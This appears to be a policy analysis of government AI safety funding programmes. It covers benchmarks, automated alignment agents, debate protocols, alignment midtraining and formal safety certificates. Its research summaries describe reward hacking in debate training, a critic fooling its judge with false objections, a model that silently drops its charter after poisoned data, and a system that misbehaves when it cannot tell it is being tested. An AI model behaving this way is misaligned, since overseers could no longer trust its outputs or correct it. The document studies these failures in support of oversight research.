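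The "around half" figure depends on what Ren and colleagues counted as a safety benchmark. They included QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use both in experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. A high correlation on GPQA is little evidence of whether a supervision method works. The study also compares different models, whereas a grant-holder would often apply a method to one model and measure the change. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. In work on corrupted images, for example, later teams moved away from measures that controlled for capability.

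The way a safety benchmark is scored can change how closely its results correlate with general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each record safe or unsafe. R-Judge's official score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the team scored the same answers by the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe. On the official score, a program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

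Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks across seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off. The apparent trade-off disappeared when they had 18 models, with a correlation of +0.02. A funder that computes such figures from a handful of models could easily be misled.

Safety also does not seem to be a single quantity that can be set against capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reduces eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, to three separate abilities. One is strictness in refusing requests, and models that score well on it tend to refuse harmless requests too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that tests with the same capability label ranked models consistently, but tests with the same safety label did not. The safety tests are not necessarily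 bad, because a concept such as fairness may have several parts.

A funder therefore can't measure what a project adds to safety by subtracting a capability score from a safety score. It can follow a more modest recommendation from Ren and colleagues by requiring every team that proposes a safety benchmark to report how closely its scores correlate with capability. NSF's reviewers would then have evidence to consult when an applicant claims that a safety gain is more than a side effect of greater capability.

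### When safety work raises capability

A strict rule against capability gains would exclude useful safety research. For example, stopping a hospital's AI assistant from inventing drug doses makes it both safer and more capable. Companies also have a reason to leave out safety methods that make their products worse, so methods that improve both safety and capability may be the most likely to reach users.

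ARIA expects its safety programme to make AI models more capable. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says frontier companies will be able to use the programme's free tools to train models that are better at formal reasoning. A proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a program has to be correct in every case, not only those someone thought to test. Better models would then make ARIA's tools more useful.

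Ren and colleagues argue that general progress in AI may not reduce overall risk even when it makes models more truthful, because it also makes them more useful to someone planning an attack. Companies also have good reason to pay for improvements that customers notice. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

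This reply is persuasive about where public money should go, but it doesn't justify rejecting a project just because it makes a model more useful. The test should be whether the project improves safety more than the next, bigger model would anyway. NSF's condition is already close to this, since it allows safety research that also makes models more capable and excludes only work whose safety gains are a by-product of capability.

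### The commercial gap

AI Forge focuses on problems that, in DARPA's view, companies neglect because solving them will not be profitable soon. It has 15 such research challenges for university teams.

The commercial-gap rule is a weak way to separate safety from capability because it sorts projects by whether they have a commercial market. A model that runs on a warship's ageing computers may have no such market and still be no safer than any other model. Protection against jailbreaks matters for safety but is also valuable to every company that sells a chatbot. AI Forge looks like a safety programme mainly because of the subjects that the White House's AI Action Plan set for it. The rule only helps DARPA choose among problems within those subjects.

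DARPA also has competing aims. It expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and NSF hopes for capability advances that benefit national security. Although industry stands to gain, DARPA says no company has paid for the work because the research is "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals can share it before they turn it into products. This argument is reasonable and much the same as the general case for a national programme.

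Faster adoption can cancel out a gain in safety. If a new method halves the number of serious failures per thousand uses, but the added confidence leads agencies to use AI three times as often, the total number of failures rises by half. A programme that wants both reliability and adoption would have to track the failure rate and the amount of use to know whether it had reduced risk.

Companies can also quickly take up problems they had neglected, which is a good reason for DARPA to review its challenges every six months. Frontier companies helped agree the original list. They know best what they are not working on, but they also have an incentive to nominate work they want someone else to fund.

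### Additionality and the change to Safeguarded AI

Judging whether a grant is additional requires a forecast of what would happen without it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA defines a programme as seeking something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". In 2025 the agency applied this test to Safeguarded AI and cancelled the largest grant it had planned for the programme.

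ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), a call for proposals, offered one organisation £18 million, about 30% of the programme's £59 million. The winner would have spent 2026 and 2027 on machine learning, adapting frontier AI so that it could produce the mathematical models and proofs a gatekeeper needs. Applicants had to choose measures of progress, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict their own results, allowing for the general improvement of AI. The application therefore tested for additionality, because a team whose predicted results were no better than the general trend would have had little to offer.

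ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explained in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default". As the deadline approached, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process at once, and the chief executive agreed.

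The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let *V* be the value of a result and *p* the chance that someone else would produce it anyway. If the funded project is certain to succeed, the public money adds

(1 − *p*) × *V*

If a result has an 80% chance of arriving without the grant, the grant adds only a fifth of the result's value on average. An £18 million grant would therefore need to produce a result worth at least £90 million to cover its cost. A result worth half as much can be the better choice if it has only a 10% chance of arriving anyway, because funding it would add 45% of the first result's value, more than twice as much as funding the first. ARIA has not published a probability, so these figures are only an illustration.

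The calculation changes if the grant produces a result sooner. Suppose a tool would be worth £10 million a year for ten years, and companies would certainly build it two years later than a funded team. The grant then adds £20 million of a possible £100 million, again a fifth. For a safety tool, those two years could be worth much more than £20 million if dangerous systems first appeared during them.

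The £18 million stayed within the programme. Ammann reports that ARIA moved it to the open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof, to make them more ambitious and deliver them sooner. The tools had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems such as electricity grids, but ARIA widened their scope to include software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a mathematically proven firewall that could protect internet-connected power and water systems.

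In May 2026 Ammann gave a second reason for changing course. The original plan was to show that a gatekeeper worked and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through one. International agreement in time had become less likely, so the programme changed its goal to making society more resilient. This reason is separate from additionality, because even a gatekeeper that nobody else would build would reduce risk very little if governments did not require it and companies did not use it. Faster AI progress explains why ARIA stopped funding machine learning, but not why it changed the programme's goal.

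The evidence since then mostly supports Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This test supports the forecast only in part, because rebuilding a program is easier than proving it correct.

ARIA also gave up the chance to create an independent institution to look after the technology. Frontier companies may well deliver the machine learning by default, but they are unlikely to supply such an institution. The £18 million was meant for a British non-profit with strong security and a board whose sole mission would be to ensure that its technology served humanity. ARIA had barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

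### Whether companies will supply alignment anyway

Dalrymple's forecast was about capabilities, which companies compete to improve. If companies will also supply alignment without public money, the same argument applies to much of the safety budget. The best recent test is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme on AI agents that do alignment research themselves.

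The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

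(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one benchmark. The team hid one more benchmark from the agents.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had 28 experienced safety researchers propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method outperformed theirs on all seven. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees,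 and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

In a test closer to commercial practice, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Outside replication would be valuable because Anthropic's models acted as researchers and monitors in this work, and as auditors and judges in the main study's behavioural tests.

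*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) came with free code for an agent that corrects safety failures with little human help. Anthropic has also reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. These results make it fairly likely that companies will fix well-known, measurable failures without government help. A public grant for one more training method against sycophancy would now add little to what companies would do anyway.

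The case is weaker for other kinds of alignment work. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, so they cannot start on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would be slow. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

The fixes also seemed to make models less useful. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within the margin of error, and the check for lost capability could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. It is still unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance, although several of the runs started from the same model. A company might decide against such a fix if its customers notice the difference.

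The agents' success also depended on previously published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. Improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The agents mostly refined known ideas, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy followed one earlier approach.

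Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. If that division of labour holds, public money will add most when spent on new ways to measure failures, ideas not yet in the literature, and independent checks on the fixes that companies say they have found.

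## Research on making AI follow human intent

The Alignment Project set out mainly to fund new ideas. UK AISI deliberately picked research areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, according to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. AISI gives each discipline its own list of problems.

UK AISI seeks research ranging from theory to experiment. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* draws on the study of how much computing a problem requires, and invites work on when a weak supervisor can reliably check a more powerful AI system and when no method could. *Learning Theory* concerns why training settles on one solution rather than another, the question behind goal misgeneralisation. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests that economists can treat an AI system as an agent with its own interests and look for rules that make good behaviour its best choice. Nearer the experimental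 end, *Cognitive Science* covers the systematic mistakes of the people whose ratings train AI systems. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for tests of whether a system games its rewards or holds back its abilities during training.

Many of the questions concern one method, debate. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that this reflects what AISI's teams and collaborators had been working on, and asks applicants not to take it as a sign of importance. The first round's choices now matter more because there may not be another for some time. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million, and AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, despite DSIT's earlier plan for a second round.

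### Checking work that people cannot judge unaided

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge. Today's chatbots learn largely from human approval, which is unreliable when the work is too hard for the person approving it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes two approaches. Developers can train a system on easier tasks and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to harder ones, or they can improve the reward, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that people can check. Pfau, speaking for AISI's alignment team in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, considers existing methods inadequate even if no AI system ever tries to deceive its supervisors.

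Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to improve the reward used in training. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that relies on an external code library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without reading the program.

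The original theory shows that a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder problems by judging a debate, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can win by splitting an easy question into impossible ones. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To win, he has to identify a false one, which means factoring the number, a problem so hard that common encryption systems rely on its difficulty. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

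### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to let Bob express doubt without having to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
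3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws a true-or-false answer for each subclaim at random from Bob's probabilities, and works out what they imply for the question. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and otherwise loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the protocol compares that judgement with Bob's last probability.

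Alice's reward in each round is

stake × *s* × (outcome − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *s* is −1 if Alice called *p* too high, +1 if she called it too low and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose that in the last round, where the stake is 1, Bob gives a claim 90% and Alice calls that too high. She gains 0.9 if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such claims are true nine times out of ten, she breaks even on average, so she profits only when she knows something that Bob's figure leaves out.

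This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth.

The theory guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least a known minimum on average, however much computing power Bob has. It also guarantees that Bob has a strategy against a dishonest Alice, with computing needs tied to hers, that keeps her average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Together, these guarantees imply that once training reaches a stable point where neither side can do noticeably better, Alice answers correctly more than 1 − 5*ε* of the time, where *ε* is a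 small error tolerance. If *ε* is 1%, she answers correctly over 95% of the time.

The guarantee for an honest debater requires stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *e* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρ* × *e*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. The majority survives even if up to a sixth of all the studies are flawed, and *ρ* is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that at least one step is wrong. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it limits what debate can be used for.

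The guarantee can also require a lot of computing. The proof's upper limit on Bob's computing contains a factor of 8 for each subclaim, which makes 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The limit also grows with the number of rounds. If *ρ* is 4, *ε* is 1% and the debate goes five levels deep, another factor in the limit is about 170 billion. A real debater might need far less computing than the limit allows.

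An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error in time for the July 2026 version. UK AISI had asked in its agenda whether the original definition was the right one. It also acknowledges there that most real arguments have at least one weak point where a mistake invalidates the whole argument. The original theorems assume that everyone knows where those points are, which is unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language.

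Another difficulty is that evidence can be correlated. Ten news reports may seem to support a claim strongly, but they count as one if they all copied the same press release. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail because nobody has a good way to combine such evidence. The theory is more encouraging about how much human time debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge may need to inspect only a little of a debate to reach the right verdict.

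### Debate in experiments

The best evidence that debate can improve training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

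Ordinary training soon led to reward hacking, where the model exploits mistakes in the scoring. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% for ordinary training. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and ordinary training.

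The gain of two percentage points is small, but keeping it as training continues matters more than its size, because on real tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The result also depended on a limit on the length of critiques, which the theory doesn't supply. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton's team discusses, the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

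Debate is also meant to help human judges, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only 7.6 percentage points above what guessing would score. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy further, from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after.

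Debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Voting and discussion among several AI judges did not significantly improve results. A company that wants to automate supervision therefore cannot assume that what helps people will also help a weaker model.

People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show which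 tricks worked. The team kept only debates in which a trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. However, training AI systems to win debates would similarly select for tricks that sway judges.

It is also unclear how well debate will work as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can lead a judge to the right verdict while using true but selective evidence to influence the judge's other beliefs.

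### Teaching principles instead of examples

Developers can also try to make good behaviour carry over to situations that nobody supervised. In one method, alignment midtraining, they train a model on many documents about how it should behave before training it on examples of its task. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with funding from the Alignment Project.

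In one experiment, models had to assign ships to trade routes in a fictional world. One group read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximised profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, each group usually followed the one it had read about. The first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

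The effect was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

In another test, the examples covered only five of the seven rules. Midtraining raised the larger model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better versions of the method without publishing enough detail for outsiders to copy them. The study is still a good use of public money, because it independently checks a technique that companies rely on.

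### Three funded projects

UK AISI presents three grants as examples of the Alignment Project's range. The funder's descriptions include goals but no thresholds for success, so the tests suggested below are only one way to judge the projects.

#### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system intended to explain the world without pursuing goals. The system records where each piece of web data came from and how much to trust it. If a blog says a medicine is harmless, for example, the system should record this as the blog's claim, not as a fact. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce its incentive to deceive.

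This is a prover-verifier scheme, in which a trusted but weaker system, the verifier, checks a stronger one, the prover, that need not be trusted. The verifier's probabilities should be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. More importantly, they should stay calibrated after the prover has been trained intensively to get false claims accepted, since that is when the judge failed in ordinary training at Google DeepMind. People who read the exchange should also spot the system's errors more often than people who see only its answer.

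#### Rules and incentives

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues apply mechanism design, the economics of choosing rules so that self-interested people produce a good result, and information design, which concerns who should know what. UK AISI explains why existing results need more work. Under one well-known theorem, an employer who does not know everything a worker could do should pay the worker a fixed share of the output. But this result depends on the worker being unable to do anything disastrous, such as sabotage, which nobody should assume of a powerful AI system.

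The project also studies "memory design", since a developer can make an AI system forget in a way that no employer can make a worker forget. Suppose a system gains *G* from misbehaving in real use and loses *L* if it misbehaves in a test. If a share *t* of its tasks are tests and it can't tell which, misbehaviour doesn't pay when

*t* × *L* > (1 − *t*) × *G*

If one task in ten is a test, the loss must be more than nine times the gain. This rule no longer holds if the system remembers earlier tests and recognises the next one, as it may. This is a simple illustration, not one of the project's findings.

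The project will succeed if its models predict, before an experiment, how real AI systems respond to a change in rules or memory, and if the rules it recommends reduce harm with less loss of usefulness than simple restrictions. A theorem about perfectly rational agents would not be enough, because language models may not respond to incentives as those agents do.

#### Predictable training

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict where it will stop. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, works more like a ball without friction. It keeps moving, and mathematicians can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape.

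A fair test would train many copies of a model and compare the results with the forecast. If the theory predicts that 70% of copies will learn the intended goal, about 61 to 79 out of 100 should do so. The next step is to raise that share by changing the settings. The team hopes to steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", but the aligned solution will not always be the more complex one, so someone still has to recognise which solutions are aligned. The researchers will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Those gains would be useful to companies even if the steering failed, so they should not count as evidence that the steering works.

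### How far the theory is from current models

The theorems about debate could all be true and still have little bearing on real AI systems. Their guarantees apply at a stable point of the game, and UK AISI acknowledges that they hold only if training gets close enough to one. The guarantees also concern average behaviour, so a system that is honest 99% of the time could still lie when lying does the most damage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

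The funders reply that testing alone cannot give enough assurance either. UK AISI wants formal guarantees as well as experiments, and quotes one of the programme's advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, who says provable guarantees suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Her point is that systems tend to learn to exploit any weakness in the reward they are trained on, so a method that has worked so far may fail when used to train a stronger system. Schmidt Sciences, a charity that helps fund the Alignment Project, has a further reason to support basic research. One goal in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is to find approaches that will not become obsolete as the technology changes.

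The DeepMind experiment partly supports the funders. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led the work on prover-estimator debate, also took part in the experiment, and the theoretical idea of debate did improve the training of a capable model. But the experiment used a simple exchange between a solver and a critic, without the probabilities and rising stakes on which the theorems depend, so their guarantees do not yet cover the version that worked. The word limit that made it work came from trial and error.

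DARPA's In the Moment programme measures how closely a system's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers in difficult situations, such as deciding which casualties to treat first. Researchers can give people and the system the same decisions and compare their choices, so they don't need a theory of oversight. But this works only where people can do the task themselves, while scalable oversight is also meant for tasks where they may not be able to. A system that matches people perfectly will also repeat their mistakes, and it cannot match two trusted doctors when they disagree.

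### Whose intent counts

"Human intent" could refer to what any of several parties wants. When Alice uses an AI assistant to book a trip, she wants the cheapest ticket, the company that runs the assistant wants her to book with its partners, and the government may want a record of her journey. Other travellers would prefer that the assistant not reserve ten seats and then cancel nine.

UK AISI defines alignment as building systems that operate "according to our goals" but doesn't specify whose goals it means. The Alignment Project's two main research questions are narrower, since both concern preventing actions that endanger collective security. This limits what any user or company may ask of a system, but leaves open whose wishes the system should follow within that limit. AI Forge has a more clearly defined customer, the American government, including its armed forces. That government's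 intentions may conflict with those of many other people.

The technical methods do not determine whose intent an AI should follow. In the shipping experiment, midtraining instilled the profit motive about as well as the charter. The theory of debate treats human judgement as a source of correct answers but does not specify whose judgement to use. A panel of judges helps when the judges disagree about a fact, as in Carro's study, but there is no correct answer to find when they vote on whether the assistant should favour Alice or the company.

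A funder can reasonably start with dangers that almost everyone wants to avoid, because that research does not require agreement about everything else. But the same methods would also make a system more obedient to an owner with harmful aims. Bergemann and Morris's project comes closest to addressing this problem, because mechanism design deals with people who want different things. An economist can show what Alice, the company and the public would each lose under each rule, but someone else has to decide how much each of them should count.

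## Research on mathematical safety guarantees

Safeguarded AI began with the idea of letting an AI system act only when there is a proof that its actions will stay within agreed limits. If the proof is sound, nobody needs to know what goals the system has learned. Researchers use debate and alignment midtraining, by contrast, to make the system itself behave better.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that an AI system with safety guarantees needs. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The idea comes from formal verification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes. Engineers give a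 tool a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property they want, and some tools return a certificate along with the answer "yes". A certificate is a mathematical object that shows a specification holds. Like a completed sudoku, it is quick to check even if it took a long time to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The comparison is a little generous to the approach, because steel obeys well-known laws, whereas many AI systems act among people, whose behaviour is much harder to predict.

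Each part can be more or less rigorous. The paper grades them on separate scales, and this table shows a few of the steps.

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
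| Specification | Judges' general impressions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests that would eventually cover every input | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### The gatekeeper design

Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, published in 2024, turned this approach into a working procedure. For an AI controller that balances an electricity grid, it would go roughly as follows:

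1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and set limits, such as the highest acceptable chance of a blackout.
2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that the controller keeps to the limits, and produce a certificate.
4. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. If the proof fails, the training process can use the failed cases as new examples.
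5. The controller runs the grid. A backup controller takes over whenever the system cannot verify that the main one is safe.

The backup would perform less well, but it would come with stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

Dalrymple wanted specifications to limit the harm that an AI system causes, measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose a hospital loses power in a storm. The outage would not count against the AI controller if the storm would have caused it anyway. It would count if the controller had just switched off the hospital's second supply line. The world model therefore has to predict what would happen with and without the controller's actions.

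Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work kept secret by default, because a method that makes AI systems reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. The mathematical tools would be open to everyone, partly so that countries could check certificates from one another's AI systems.

ARIA also funded teams to prepare applications. One team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, aimed to give numerical guarantees for AI systems that run business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). The team planned to model each process as a series of steps with known probabilities and analyse it with PRISM, an existing verification tool.

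### The 2026 version

Ammann's revised plan leaves the machine learning to frontier companies. It has two parts, Tooling and Applications, and runs until the end of 2027.

Tooling begins with theory, for which ARIA lists 22 projects. Their joint task is to define a mathematical language for models, specifications and certificates. For example, a model of a power grid needs equations for voltages, on-off states for switches and probabilities for the weather, and engineers currently use a different language for each. A common language would let them combine the pieces and reason about the whole. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory that led to today's SQL databases.

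The infrastructure teams are building a database to store and check this work. Existing proof software suits a person working on one proof at a time, whereas Ammann expects many AI agents to work in parallel on much larger proofs. Each agent would have its own copy of the database, which could reject any new entry that lacked a valid proof.

People would still have to decide whether the specifications and assumptions are right, and mistakes in them become the main remaining danger as AI agents take over the proofs. The teams working on human-AI interaction are therefore looking for ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases, so that a few people can supervise many agents.

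Tooling also includes what Ammann calls sociotechnical integration. Somebody has to choose an acceptable chance of a blackout, and the people who would lose power may disagree with the company that would pay to prevent it. A regulator who receives a valid proof also needs to know that it applies to the system in use, not an earlier version, and the company may want to demonstrate this without revealing trade secrets.

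Applications start with cybersecurity, where ARIA now funds eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals gives the example of software that manages a private network. The team would prove that only authorised devices can find and reach each machine, and that this stays true when an administrator adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. For example, the proof would show that an employee's lost laptop cannot connect once the administrator has removed it. The proof would assume that the encryption of the network's traffic and the system that issues identities work correctly, so it would not cover a thief who tricks that system into issuing a new identity.

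The gatekeeper was supposed to guarantee what an AI controller would do in the world. In the cybersecurity projects, AI helps to write software and proofs, and the guarantee applies to the software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that ordinary software is easier to verify because engineers can judge it against a known description of the machine that runs it, while the designers of an AI system know its environment only in part. However, a proof about a network limits what a misbehaving AI agent can reach without preventing it from misusing the access it has.

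### A certificate, worked through

To illustrate what a certificate does, suppose an AI controller manages a machine whose danger level is a whole number from 0 to 5. The machine shuts down safely at level 0 and fails at level 5. In the engineers' model, each step from any other level raises the level by one with probability 0.25 and lowers it by one with probability 0.75. The specification requires that a machine starting at level 1 have at most a 2% chance of failing.

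Testing could estimate this chance from many runs. A certificate gives a limit without any runs. Let

*B*(*k*) = (1/3)^(5 − *k*)

where *k* is the current level. This gives each level a score:

| Level | 0 (shutdown) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | 1/243 | 1/81 | 1/27 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |

The checker has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it equals 1 at failure, and that it does not rise on average from one step to the next. A rise in level triples the score and a fall divides it by three, so the average score after one step is

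0.25 × 3*B*(*k*) + 0.75 × *B*(*k*)/3 = *B*(*k*)

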